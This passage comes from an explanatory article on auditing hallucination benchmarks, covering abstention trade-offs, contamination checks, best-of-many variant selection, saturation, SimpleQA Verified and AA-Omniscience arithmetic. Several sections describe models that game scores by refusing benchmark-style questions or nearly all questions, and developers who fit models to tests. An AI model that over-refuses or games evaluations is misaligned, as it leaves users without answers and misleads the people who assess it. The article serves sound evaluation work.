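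The difference between the abstention rates on unanswerable and answerable questions was about 33 points both before and after the fine-tuning (calculated from the published rates), so nothing had improved. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it fell from about 53 points to 32. Both models' accuracy on the questions they attempted also stayed about the same, so they hadn't mainly dropped the answers that were likely to be wrong.

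This comparison requires the original model, which outsiders often don't have. They can still look for a refusal habit by testing the model on other topics, wordings and formats.

### New topics

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier work showing that abstention learned through fine-tuning often fails to carry over to new subjects. Wei, Yang and colleagues found an example when they tested several training methods on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems unlike the factual questions in CRAG. One method, R-Tuning, fine-tunes a model to say "I don't know" to every training question that it got wrong in all 256 attempts.

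| Method | Net score on CRAG | Right on GSM8K | Wrong on GSM8K | Abstained on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 5.3 | 83.0% | 16.3% | 0.7% |
| Fine-tuning on right answers only | 1.4 | 16.3% | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| R-Tuning | 15.2 | 2.4% | 6.4% | 91.3% |
| TruthRL | 37.2 | 84.6% | 12.7% | 2.7% |

R-Tuning looks like an improvement on CRAG, but the tuned model refuses nearly all of GSM8K, most of which the original model could solve. A hallucination benchmark that resembled CRAG would not show this damage.

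However, the refusals may reflect lost ability as well as style. Fine-tuning on right answers alone also ruined the model's arithmetic, so the R-Tuning model may have been refusing problems it could no longer solve. An evaluator could check this by making it answer every problem.

TruthRL passed this test, but its abstention didn't transfer perfectly to harder factual questions. On MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, Qwen2.5-7B without retrieved documents originally got 7.9% right and 76.7% wrong. After TruthRL training on CRAG, it got 3.6% right and 5.3% wrong. By abstaining more, it avoided most of its errors but also lost more than half of its right answers. Its net score, right minus wrong, was −1.7, still below the 0 that a program would get by always refusing.

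A transfer test should report accuracy as well as abstention, and it should cover several subjects. *Abstain-R1* (2026) found that abstention by a model trained with reinforcement learning varied by subject and question type. The models it tested rarely refused MMLU's exam-style questions, and the paper suggests this is because the exam format and possible contamination made many of the questions appear answerable.

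### Ordinary wording and familiar formats

An evaluator can test whether a model reacts to a benchmark's wording by rewriting each question as a user might ask it. "In which year did the Lilongwe Bridge open? Answer with a single year" could become "I'm writing about the Lilongwe Bridge and need the year it opened". If the model abstains on the original but confidently gives a wrong year on the rewrite, its good benchmark score won't help users.

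Models can also react to wording for reasons other than fitting to the benchmark. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) reports that when evidence neither supported nor contradicted a claim, an insistent user raised gpt-oss's abstention rate by 41.3 points, and a confident earlier reply lowered Gemma's by 31.9 points. The insistent user also asked the model to confirm the claim, so that request may have caused some of the increase. A rewording test should keep the request the same, use several rewordings and include other models for comparison. If one model's abstention rate falls much more than the others', fitting to the benchmark is a plausible explanation.

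The response format can also change a model's score. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) added an "Unknown" option to true-or-false logic questions. The accuracy of three models fell by 19.8 points on average, and the models chose "Unknown" for 34.5% of the questions. Using an irrelevant word such as "Triangular" in place of "Unknown" had almost the same effect. Adding "Unknown" to ordinary four-option questions changed little.

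When Ling and colleagues again removed the option to abstain, the models correctly answered about 66% of the questions they had abstained on. They take this as evidence that the models could answer those questions. But guessing would give 50%, and a model that knew a third of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 67%. The models probably abstained needlessly on some questions and reasonably on others.

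A more direct way to detect needless refusals is to put easy questions into the benchmark's format. The evaluator first asks the questions in ordinary conversation and keeps those the model answers correctly several times. If the model then refuses many of them in the benchmark's format, the format is causing the refusals. Researchers with access to the model from before its abstention training can also follow *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025), which sorts questions by whether that earlier model answered them correctly. The trained model should still answer the questions it got right before and abstain on the rest.

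### Keeping the wording and changing the evidence

Pairing answerable and unanswerable questions can also expose a model that refuses because of a question's topic, wording or format. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) asks eight models 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science in two versions, one with the right answer among the options and one with a fourth wrong answer in its place. Both versions let the model abstain.

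Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, show why this control is needed. They collected 1,636 questions that a household robot can answer from what it has seen and 1,636 that it can't, such as who put a vase on a table. A vision-language model told the two kinds apart with 59.6% accuracy before fine-tuning on this task and 86.5% after.

The images contributed almost nothing to the improvement. A version with random images reached 85.9%, and one with no images reached 86.5%. A simple classifier based on word frequencies also reached 85.9%. Words such as "who" were strong clues that a question called for abstention. When Wu and colleagues asked the same question about different rooms, the fine-tuned models gave identical responses, even though the question was answerable from what the robot had seen in one room but not in another.

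This benchmark had equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, so balance alone didn't prevent the problem. Pairs with identical wording would have removed the clues.

### New questions and altered facts

To test whether a model has learned a benchmark's answers, evaluators need questions whose answers it can't have memorised from the benchmark. They can, for example, use questions written after the model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends. These questions can be about old facts or new events, which test different things.

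New questions about old facts test whether a model can answer questions on the subject in general or only the published ones. The new questions need to be as difficult as the published ones, which the evaluator can check with models released before the benchmark. If those models do equally well on both sets but a recent model does much better on the published set, the recent model was probably trained on the answers.

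A question about an event after a model's training cutoff tests abstention if the model can't search the web. Kirichenko and colleagues found that more accurate models tended to abstain less appropriately on such questions. A model that refuses a benchmark's older questions but invents results for last month's elections hasn't learned to abstain in general when it lacks knowledge.

Evaluators can also change a fact that the answer depends on. For a question without a document, they might ask about the runner-up in a contest instead of the winner. A model that has learned the benchmark's answer may still name the winner. For a question with a document, they can change a date in the document and check whether the model still gives the original date.

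A model that gives the original date may know it from somewhere other than the benchmark, so the answer alone doesn't prove contamination. To check, the evaluator should make similar changes to equally well-known facts that aren't in the benchmark. If the model gives the original answer much more often for the benchmark's facts, it has probably learned them from the test.

### Public and private questions

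The simplest contamination test compares a model's scores on published questions with its scores on a private held-out set. Suppose a model would normally have a net score of 10, but it has memorised the answers to a fifth of the published questions. It would score 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 28 on the published set, but still about 10 on the private set.

Artificial Analysis compared the public and private net scores of 86 models when it launched AA-Omniscience v1.1 in October 2026. The correlation between the two was 0.991, and the public scores were 0.2 points lower on average. If many models had memorised the public answers, their public scores should have been higher, so this is good evidence against widespread score inflation from memorisation.

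The averages don't rule out that an individual model was fitted to the test. If only one of the 86 models had the 18-point gap in the example above, it would change the average difference by about 0.2 points and barely affect the correlation. Readers who suspect a particular model can compare its two scores, which Artificial Analysis plots.

The comparison also cannot detect a model that has learned to refuse questions written in the benchmark's style. The public and private questions share that style, so the model would refuse both sets equally often and get the same score on each. Even if all 86 models did this, the correlation could still be 0.991 and the average difference close to zero.

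Testing a model can also expose private questions to its developer. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, the questions pass through them. The developer doesn't receive the reference answers, but it could collect the questions and write its own answers.

*MASK*, an honesty benchmark that Scale Labs made with the Center for AI Safety, has a similar private set. It first asks a model neutral questions to find out what the model believes, then pressures it to say something else, for instance by asking it to continue a draft that contains a falsehood. A model that sincerely states a false belief is hallucinating, but it isn't lying in MASK's sense.

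The MASK leaderboard uses 500 private examples, and a separate public set is available to researchers. Scale Labs collected both sets with the same procedure and the same pool of writers so that it could detect models overfitted to the public examples. This makes the comparison fair, but it also gives both sets the same style. The writers developed the prompts by testing them against seven models, so both sets may also favour the kinds of pressure that worked on those models.

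A third set of questions can reveal whether a model has adapted to the benchmark's style. This set should come from different writers and cover the same subjects at the same difficulty, in a format that the developers haven't seen. A model that does well on the public and private sets but much worse on the third has probably adapted to that style. Evaluators should also test other models on the third set, in case it is simply harder.

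Some evidence shows how much a model can gain from practising on questions similar to a test's. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, fine-tuned a model on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' replies and vote for the better one. On ArenaHard, a test drawn from the same source, the model's win rate was 23.5% with no Arena data in the training mix and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of it. Its results on other tasks improved only a little.

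LMArena, the company that runs the website, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that ArenaHard has a fixed set of 500 questions and a language model as its judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain on Chatbot Arena itself. The objection is reasonable, but most hallucination benchmarks also have fixed questions and an automatic grader, so the experiment is more relevant to them than to Chatbot Arena.

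### Testing many variants and publishing the best

A developer can also fit a model to a test without training on it, by testing many versions and publishing only the best score. Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena in the run-up to Llama 4's release. They argue that Arena let a few companies test variants privately and withhold the scores they didn't like.

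Even identical models get different scores by chance, so choosing the highest score overstates a model's ability. Singh and colleagues submitted two copies of the same model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

LMArena replied that the identical models' confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference in their scores was ordinary noise. This is true, but a developer who publishes only the higher score exploits that noise. LMArena also denied giving large companies special treatment and said any developer could test as many variants as its capacity allowed.

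The two sides disagree most about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues' simulation suggests a large one, but their paper is inconsistent, giving about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena objected that the result depends on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differ. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks as new votes come in. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since several of the researchers work for Cohere, which submits models to Arena, and LMArena is defending its own leaderboard.

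LMArena's argument about new votes doesn't apply to a benchmark with fixed questions. Suppose a developer tests 10 equally good variants on 1,000 questions, and each variant has an independent 50% chance of getting each question right. On average, the best variant will score about 2.4 points above its true accuracy, or about 3 points with 27 variants. Real variants tend to make the same mistakes, so the gain from chance would be smaller, but rerunning the same questions wouldn't reliably remove it.

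Variants can also differ in how readily they abstain, like the models that Zhang and colleagues trained with different courage factors. A developer could submit the model with a factor of 0.2 to a benchmark that uses the F-score and the model with a factor of 1 to a benchmark that uses the net score. Each result would be accurate, but no single model would have achieved both.

Singh and colleagues recommend that Arena permanently publish the score of every variant and limit how many a developer can test at once, for example to three. If a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, LMArena instead planned to mark the released model's score as provisional until that model had received 2,000 new votes. The designers of a hallucination benchmark could similarly test the chosen variant once on questions that were not used to choose it. They should publish that score with the number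 of variants the developer tried and the exact version it released.

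## Deciding whether a perfect score means anything

A model that gets every question right, or gives no false answers, may have mastered the subject. It may also have declined the hard questions, looked up the answers, or taken a test that every other model passes too. The table lists the likely causes of a perfect score and how to check for each.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to it |
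|---|---|---|
| The model declined the hard questions | Check the attempt rate | It answered few questions |
| The questions are too easy | Run older and smaller models | They score almost as high |
| There are too few questions | Calculate the highest error rate that fits the result | The limit is too high for the intended use |
| The model found the answers by search | Run it again without web access | Its score falls sharply |
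| The answers leaked into its training data | Ask unpublished questions of the same kind | Its score falls |
| The grader is lenient | Submit answers known to be wrong | The grader accepts some of them |
| The model has mastered the subject | Run all the tests above, then ask new questions several times each | Its score holds up |

Declining hard questions can produce a hallucination rate of zero but not an accuracy of 100%. The other causes can produce either result, and several can contribute to the same score.

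A benchmark is saturated when the best systems all score so high that it no longer separates them. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* gives the example of MMLU, on which language models now exceed 90%. Haas and colleagues also regard TruthfulQA and two older sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, as saturated. A saturated benchmark can still be used to identify a model that does unusually badly, but a high score no longer sets a model apart.

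### How many questions are enough

If a model's true error rate is e and its errors are independent, the chance that it makes no errors in n answers is (1 − e)^n. The highest error rate compatible with a perfect score, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − e)^n = 0.05 gives e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for large n because ln 0.05 is about −3.

| Answers without an error | Highest compatible error rate |
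|---|---|
| 22 | 12.7% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 4,326 (all of SimpleQA) | 0.07% |

A perfect score on 100 questions doesn't rule out a model that gets 3% of similar questions wrong. If a service used such a model to answer a million questions a day, 30,000 of the answers would be wrong.

An estimate of how often a model's answers are false should use the number of questions it answered as n, not the number in the benchmark. If a model answers 40 of 1,000 questions, all correctly, the upper limit on its error rate is 7.2%, not the 0.30% that n = 1,000 would give. For a program that refuses everything, n is zero, so the result sets no limit.

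The calculation also assumes that each question is a separate test of the model. SimpleQA has 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and a model that had learned a list of those dates could answer all of them. When Haas and colleagues removed questions until no two shared a source document, 3,095 were left. Using 3,095 as the number of independent questions raises the limit from 0.07% to 0.10%.

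Choosing the best of many attempts makes a perfect score even weaker evidence. A model with a true error rate of 3% has about a 5% chance of a perfect score on 100 questions. If a developer tested 27 such models with independent errors, there would be about a 73% chance that at least one got a perfect score. The 3/n limit doesn't apply to a result chosen this way.

Small tests are also poor at ranking models near the top. Scale AI's leaderboard *Humanity's Last Exam Text Only (Preview)* gives each model a rank equal to one plus the number of models that are significantly better. A model counts as significantly better only if the bottom of its 95% confidence interval is above the top of the other model's interval. Under this rule, models scoring 100% and 95% would share first place on a 100-question test but not on a 1,000-question test.

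### Wrong reference answers limit an honest score

An honest model can't score 100% if some of the reference answers are wrong. Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions, or about 130, are faulty or ambiguous. If the reference answers to all of these are wrong, an expert who knew every true answer would score about 97%. The estimate comes from a check of 1,000 questions, so sampling error alone could put that score anywhere between about 96% and 98%.

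A score of 99% on SimpleQA would therefore need an explanation. It allows for only 43 wrong answers, so the model must have been marked correct on at least 87 of the 130 questions with faulty reference answers. The model may have memorised the answer key, or the grader may have accepted answers that didn't match the reference. The model may also have learned the same mistakes from the web pages that the question writers used.

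An evaluator can check for a leak by reading the model's answers to questions whose reference answers contain known errors. A matching answer is weak evidence of a leak if the reference repeats an error from a popular website, but much stronger evidence if the error is a typo that appears nowhere else.

Wrong reference answers also limit how low an error rate a benchmark can establish. SimpleQA, for example, could establish an error rate below 0.07% only if no more than three of its 4,326 reference answers were wrong.

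Removing easy questions can increase the share of questions with wrong reference answers. Suppose 30 of a benchmark's 1,000 references are wrong, and the designers drop 500 questions that every leading model gets right. Most of the 30 faulty questions will survive, because the grader marks true answers to them as wrong. If all 30 survive, they make up 6% of the remaining benchmark, and an expert who answers every question truthfully and correctly scores 94% instead of 97%. Designers should therefore recheck the references after filtering for difficulty, not before.

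### SimpleQA Verified

Haas and colleagues at Google made SimpleQA Verified to correct several faults in SimpleQA. They found wrong reference answers and many near-duplicate questions, and they attribute the duplicates partly to how the original project rewarded its annotators. The questions were also skewed towards certain topics and formats, with 32.8% asking for a date and 24.1% for a person's name. Some reference answers gave a full date when the question asked only for the month and year.

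They kept 1,000 of the 4,326 questions, or 23%. The table shows how Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score changed along the way.

| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Keep one question per source document | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Remove near-duplicates | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions whose source websites restrict AI crawlers | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0 |
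| Remove ambiguous questions and conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Accept a range for numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Remove questions that all leading models answer correctly | 1,000 | 55.6 |

The first and last scores are almost the same only because the later changes offset each other. Cleaning up the questions and references raised the score by 4.4 points, and removing easy questions lowered it by 2.8.

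The step that dealt with ambiguous questions and conflicting sources removed 145 questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro had apparently answered only about 36% of these correctly, compared with 56.5% of the ones that remained, so some of its supposed hallucinations were probably faults in the test. This comparison is calculated from the published scores. It treats the F-score as accuracy, which is nearly correct for a model that answers almost everything, and ignores a few references that Haas and colleagues corrected.

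Those 145 questions were 12% of the set at that stage, four times Wei and colleagues' estimate of 3%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because sources can conflict even when the reference answer is right. Haas and colleagues had also favoured hard questions in the earlier steps, which tends to raise the share of faulty ones.

The average score across 13 models barely changed between the two benchmarks, but GPT-4o lost 3.5 points, Claude Opus 4 lost 4.0 and Claude Sonnet 4 lost 4.4, while o4-mini gained 2.9. The filter may explain part of this, because when choosing between similar questions, Haas and colleagues preferred ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly. That counts directly against GPT-4o and probably also against newer Claude models that share their predecessor's gaps.

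The best result in September 2025 was Gemini 2.5 Pro's 55.6. Newer models have probably passed it, since Gemini 3 Pro did much better on the original SimpleQA in Kalai and colleagues' experiment.

When a model lists several candidate answers without settling on one, Haas and colleagues' revised grader marks the response as an abstention rather than as wrong. A model that listed several guesses whenever it was unsure could therefore have a hallucination rate of zero on SimpleQA Verified. Anyone reporting a rate from this benchmark should count such lists separately.

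### What changes when a model can search

Haas and colleagues did not give models access to tools in their main results. When they turned tools on, the models' performance was nearly perfect. This is unsurprising, because SimpleQA's annotators could only use questions whose answers had support from at least two websites.

Without search, a model has to recall the fact, or recognise that its memory is unreliable and abstain. If it can search, it instead has to write a good query, choose a trustworthy page and copy the answer correctly. These are useful skills, but a model could have all of them while remembering little and being unable to detect which of its memories are wrong. An abstention with search also means that the model couldn't find the answer, rather than that it couldn't recall it.

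Evaluators should publish separate scores for models with and without search. FACTS Parametric, the memory test in Cheng and colleagues' FACTS suite, runs without search. They based its questions on topics that many users had shown interest in and required every answer to have support in Wikipedia. Models have very likely been trained on Wikipedia, so when a model answers wrongly, it is more likely that it failed to recall the fact than that it never encountered it.

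To test abstention in a system that searches the web, designers need questions that can't be answered from the web, such as ones whose answers nobody has published. A model with near-perfect scores on single facts can still be unreliable in longer answers, as Fan and colleagues showed using long conversations.

Search can also lead a model to a copy of the benchmark that includes the answers. An evaluator can log every page the model opens and recalculate the score without the questions where it opened such a copy. Even without a leak, the model may find the same mistaken page that an annotator used and so match a wrong answer in the key. A score above the 97% ceiling is therefore less suspicious with search than without it.

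Other software around a model can matter as much as search. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for one model on a set of interactive puzzles. Astra scored 62.7% with a standard program that let it carry forward notes it chose to keep. It scored 99.9% with a program that also preserved its reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations. The runs used different reasoning settings too, so the program may not account for the whole gap. A reader who saw only the higher score could credit the model alone for what the model and the program achieved together.

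### Removing saturated questions

When Artificial Analysis removed saturated questions from AA-Omniscience to make version 1.1, most models' net scores fell. The company notes on its results page that the drop reflects the change in questions, not a decline in the models.

Suppose a leading model answers 1,000 questions, and the designers then remove 200 that all the leading models got right.

| | All 1,000 questions | Remaining 800 questions |
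|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60% | 50% |
| Wrong | 20% | 25% |
| Abstained | 20% | 25% |
| Net score | 40 | 25 |
| Conditional hallucination rate | 50% | 50% |

The model's answers are the same in both columns, but its net score falls by 15 points. A newer model with a net score of 35 on the shorter version would appear worse than the older model, which originally scored 40. But if the newer model also answered the 200 missing questions correctly, its score on the full version would be 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 35 = 48.

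Removing these questions also widens the gaps between leading models. If two models both got all 200 right, a 10-point difference between them on the full version becomes 12.5 points on the shorter one. The wider gap makes the models easier to tell apart, but a reader comparing the two versions might think one developer had increased its lead.

On a November 2026 copy of the AA-Omniscience page, Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score on version 1.1 (54), followed by Claude Opus 5.5 (48) and Claude Fable 5.1 (46). Comparing these with scores from the first version would understate progress. Artificial Analysis avoids this by also plotting models' scores on both versions. Designers who have saved the original responses can do the same for models that are no longer available by leaving out the removed questions and recalculating the scores.

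The removed questions are worth keeping as a separate test. If a later model gets them wrong, it has lost an ability that earlier models had, and the main score wouldn't show this.

### Getting the same question right every time

Designers can make a saturated benchmark informative again by requiring more than one correct answer to each question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) introduced a Google DeepMind benchmark that does this with 544 easy questions about text and images. One question shows several coffee mugs and asks how many of the front mugs have no steam rising from them.

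The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants. According to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), a model gets credit for a family only if it answers each of the four questions correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers. The models had no web search and couldn't run code.

On a single attempt, the top three models were within a point of each other, with GPT-6.2 Astra at 97.8%, GPT-6.2 Sol at 97.3% and Gemini 4 Neon at 96.8%. Under the stricter rule, the top five ranged from 92.4% for Astra, made by Google's competitor OpenAI, to 80.5% for Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon. The weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%.

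If Astra had an independent 97.8% chance of getting each answer right, it would get all 16 in a family right only about 70% of the time. Its actual score is 92.4%, so its errors are concentrated in a few families, and a developer can look for a shared cause there. With only 136 families, however, the score has a margin of error of about four or five points.

Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if they thought a failure would look absurd and at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, so the exam doesn't measure how often models fail easy questions in general. Readers also can't compare Astra's 92.4% with the human raters' average of 90.8%, because the raters attempted each question only once.

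A program that always refused would score close to zero, because "I don't know" is not a correct answer to a question such as how many mugs there are. It could earn points only on questions with false premises, and only if the grader accepted a plain refusal. Kelly and colleagues found such questions among the failures they collected when planning the exam. But the score, like accuracy, gives no credit for abstaining, so the exam measures reliability rather than hallucination.

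To keep the questions difficult, Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* invites the public to submit everyday questions that current models get wrong. If Google adds these questions, the exam will have the same problem with comparisons over time as AA-Omniscience.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026), staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and assessed the answers by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, but some chatbots presented outdated information as current or applied the rules of one part of the UK to all of it.

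Ten weeks of daily questions produce about 1,540 answers per chatbot, but they cover only 22 questions. If a chatbot made no errors, its 70 correct answers to each question would put an upper bound of about 4% on its daily error rate for that question, assuming errors on different days were independent. Its error rate on other questions of the same kind could still be as high as 12.7%. No chatbot repeated the core misinformation behind some of the more sensitive questions, which is reassuring about those questions, but there are too few of them to show that the chatbots would resist misinformation in general.

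Full Fact judges answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. The criteria don't treat abstention as a separate outcome. Going by their wording, a chatbot that always replied "I don't know" would be perfectly consistent and would make no false claims about the subject. It might also get some credit for transparency, which includes communicating uncertainty. But it would fail the requirements to represent the evidence and support informed participation. Because a chatbot that never answers could get a top mark for consistency, readers should look at all five results together.

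The charity Full Fact promises in its project plan, *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, to publish the results in full, and the first report includes the questions and model answers. This lets outsiders check the assessments, but developers could also train on the answers. If a chatbot gets a perfect result in a later round, Full Fact will need new questions to find out whether the chatbot has become more reliable.

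## Auditing a published hallucination rate

Leaderboards and news reports usually give a hallucination rate without the counts used to calculate it. For AA-Omniscience, readers can often work out these counts from the other published figures.

### How AA-Omniscience works

At its launch in November 2025, the benchmark had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. According to the launch paper, *AA-Omniscience*, these fields account for 44% of US wages. A program built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources. It then revised or dropped questions that were ambiguous or depended on a particular document, such as one asking when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified.

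Models answer from memory, without search or documents. The prompt calls for just the answer and states that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong. This discloses only part of the rubric, because the prompt doesn't mention that the net score deducts a full point for each error.

The grader marks each response as correct, partial, wrong or not attempted. A partial answer is accurate but has the wrong level of detail, such as "25" when the reference is 24.8. It adds nothing to the net score. It counts in the denominator of the hallucination rate, but not as an error.

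The grader's original instructions have weaknesses. In one example, a response disclaims knowledge of who proposed a thought experiment but suggests Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The instructions count this as not attempted, although the reference answer is Ginet. A response that suggested two wrong names this way would presumably not lose a point either. The examples are also inconsistent, because "100.2 million" is correct when the reference is 100 million, but "28.1 million" is only partial when the reference is 28 million.

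Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions, also on 42 topics. The company removed saturated questions and the 600 it had made public, added new questions, and corrected others.

### Different leaders on every measure

Claude 4.1 Opus led at launch with a net score of 4.8. The table shows the leaders on three later copies of the leaderboard.

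| Leaderboard | Highest net score | Highest accuracy | Lowest hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AA-Omniscience*, March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 33 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview, 56% | Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude 4 Opus, 0% |
| *AA-Omniscience*, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 44 | Claude Fable 5.1, 67% | MiniCPM5-1B, 1% |
| *AA-Omniscience* v1.1, November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Fable 5.1, 68% | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% |

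No model led on two measures at once, so a developer can often find one on which its model looks good.

Artificial Analysis also changed the grader. It used one Google model at launch, replaced it with another in the first half of 2026, and switched to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna in August. The leading model came from the grader's developer in March (Google) and September (OpenAI), but not at launch, when Anthropic's model led under a Google grader, or in November, when Google's led under an OpenAI one. These results don't show that the graders favoured their own developers' models, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led by only one point in September, which a small bias could have produced.

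Chance could have produced it too. If the questions are independent samples of what a model might be asked, a leading model's net score has a margin of error of about two points on 6,000 questions, and two or three points on version 1.1's 3,000 questions. Gemini 4 Carbon's six-point lead over Claude Opus 5.5 in November is therefore fairly secure, but the two-point gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 could be due to chance.

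### Recovering the three outcomes

Any two of accuracy, net score and hallucination rate are enough to calculate the third. They also give the shares of questions a model answered correctly, answered wrongly, and left unanswered or answered partially. With all figures as fractions:

- wrong = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)
- wrong = accuracy − net score
- accuracy = (net score + hallucination rate) / (1 + hallucination rate)

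The first two follow from the definitions, and combining them gives the third. Whatever is neither correct nor wrong is unanswered or partial.

The March page gives unrounded figures, so the answer counts can be recovered exactly. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 0.559, or 3,354 correct answers out of 6,000. Its hallucination rate of 0.9093, applied to the other 2,646 questions, gives 2,406 wrong answers and leaves 240 unanswered or partial. The net score should be (3,354 − 2,406)/6,000, or 15.8 points out of 100, and the page lists 16.

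The table shows results for several models. All the shares are calculated, and those for Claude 4.1 Opus and the two models from November could be off by about a percentage point because they are based on rounded figures. The last column excludes partial answers.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered or partial | Hallucination rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus, at launch | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% | 46% |
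| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, March | 56% | 40% | 4% | 91% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, March | 55% | 22% | 22% | 50% | 29% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, March | 14% | 21% | 65% | 25% | 61% |
| Gemma 3 270M, March | 1% | 32% | 67% | 32% | 97% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, November | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, November | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 7% |

The two Gemini 3 models have nearly the same accuracy, but the newer one gave 1,067 fewer wrong answers and only 39 fewer correct ones. A hallucination benchmark should detect this kind of improvement, which accuracy alone would not show.

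Gemma 3 270M, an open model with only 270 million parameters, has a lower hallucination rate than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Its rate looks moderate because it left most questions unanswered or gave partial answers. Its definite answers were almost all wrong, with 52 correct and 1,931 incorrect.

The ranking of Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon depends on the penalty for wrong answers. Fable's share of correct answers is about nine percentage points higher than Carbon's, but its share of wrong answers is also about 17 percentage points higher. Fable would rank above Carbon if a wrong answer lost less than about 0.54 points, and below it if the penalty were higher.

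The hallucination rate also depends on the reasoning effort setting. In March, GPT-5.2 got 37.7% right and 37.7% wrong at medium effort, and 43.8% right and 44.8% wrong at its highest effort. Its hallucination rate rose from 61% to 80%, although its net score fell by only one point. If a report gives "GPT-5.2's hallucination rate" without the setting, readers can't tell which figure it means.

### What a 4% hallucination rate means

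Gemini 4 Argon's hallucination rate of 4% means that, of the questions it didn't answer correctly, it answered 4% wrongly and abstained or gave a partial answer on the other 96%. The rate doesn't show how often a user would receive a wrong answer, because that also depends on how often the model answers correctly.

Argon's accuracy isn't among the three highest that the page lists, but we can use its net score to estimate an upper limit. Claude Fable 5.1 had the third-highest net score, 46, so Argon's was at most about 46. With a hallucination rate of 4%, that means an accuracy of at most (0.46 + 0.04)/1.04, or about 48%.

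At that accuracy, Argon would answer about 2% of all questions incorrectly, and about 4% of the answers it gave would be wrong. That last figure matches the hallucination rate only by coincidence. A model with the same rate but 10% accuracy would answer 3.6% of the questions incorrectly, which would be 26% of the answers it gave.

Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, makes this mistake and also appears to name the wrong model. The article says Carbon hallucinates "4.2% of the time", citing leaderboard data from 7 November. But in the copy of the leaderboard from the start of that month, Argon's rate was 4% and Carbon's was 11%. The two errors partly cancel out, because Carbon gives a wrong answer to about 4.6% of all questions, which is close to the reported figure. A reader who checked only whether the number was plausible wouldn't notice either error.

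Voss then compares the figure with rates from Vectara's leaderboard, such as 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Those rates are shares of summaries that contain a hallucination, so both the task and the denominator differ. The article also states that Grok 4.2 hallucinated on roughly 22% of complex questions, based on AA-Omniscience data. If that figure is the benchmark's hallucination rate, the share of all questions Grok 4.2 got wrong must be lower.

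### A model that answers almost nothing

In May 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had a net score of −1. Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026) called this the highest score in its size class. Other models with fewer than two billion parameters scored between about −70 and −89. MiniCPM5-1B declined to answer the vast majority of questions.

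Combining the net score with September's hallucination rate of 1% gives an accuracy between 0% and 1%, or at most about 60 correct answers out of 6,000. The estimate is rough because the two figures come from different months and the grader changed in between. The negative net score also means that the model, which had the lowest hallucination rate on the September leaderboard, was wrong more than half the time when it gave a definite answer.

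The model still misleads users far less often than the other small models do. But a program that refused every question would have scored 0 and ranked first in the size class.

*AA-Omniscience* acknowledges that a model can score well by refusing everything. At launch, a model that always refused would have placed fourth of 36. The paper argues that the problem was rare in practice, since the lowest attempt rate was 42% and the next lowest was 65%. About six months after launch, a model came close to refusing everything.

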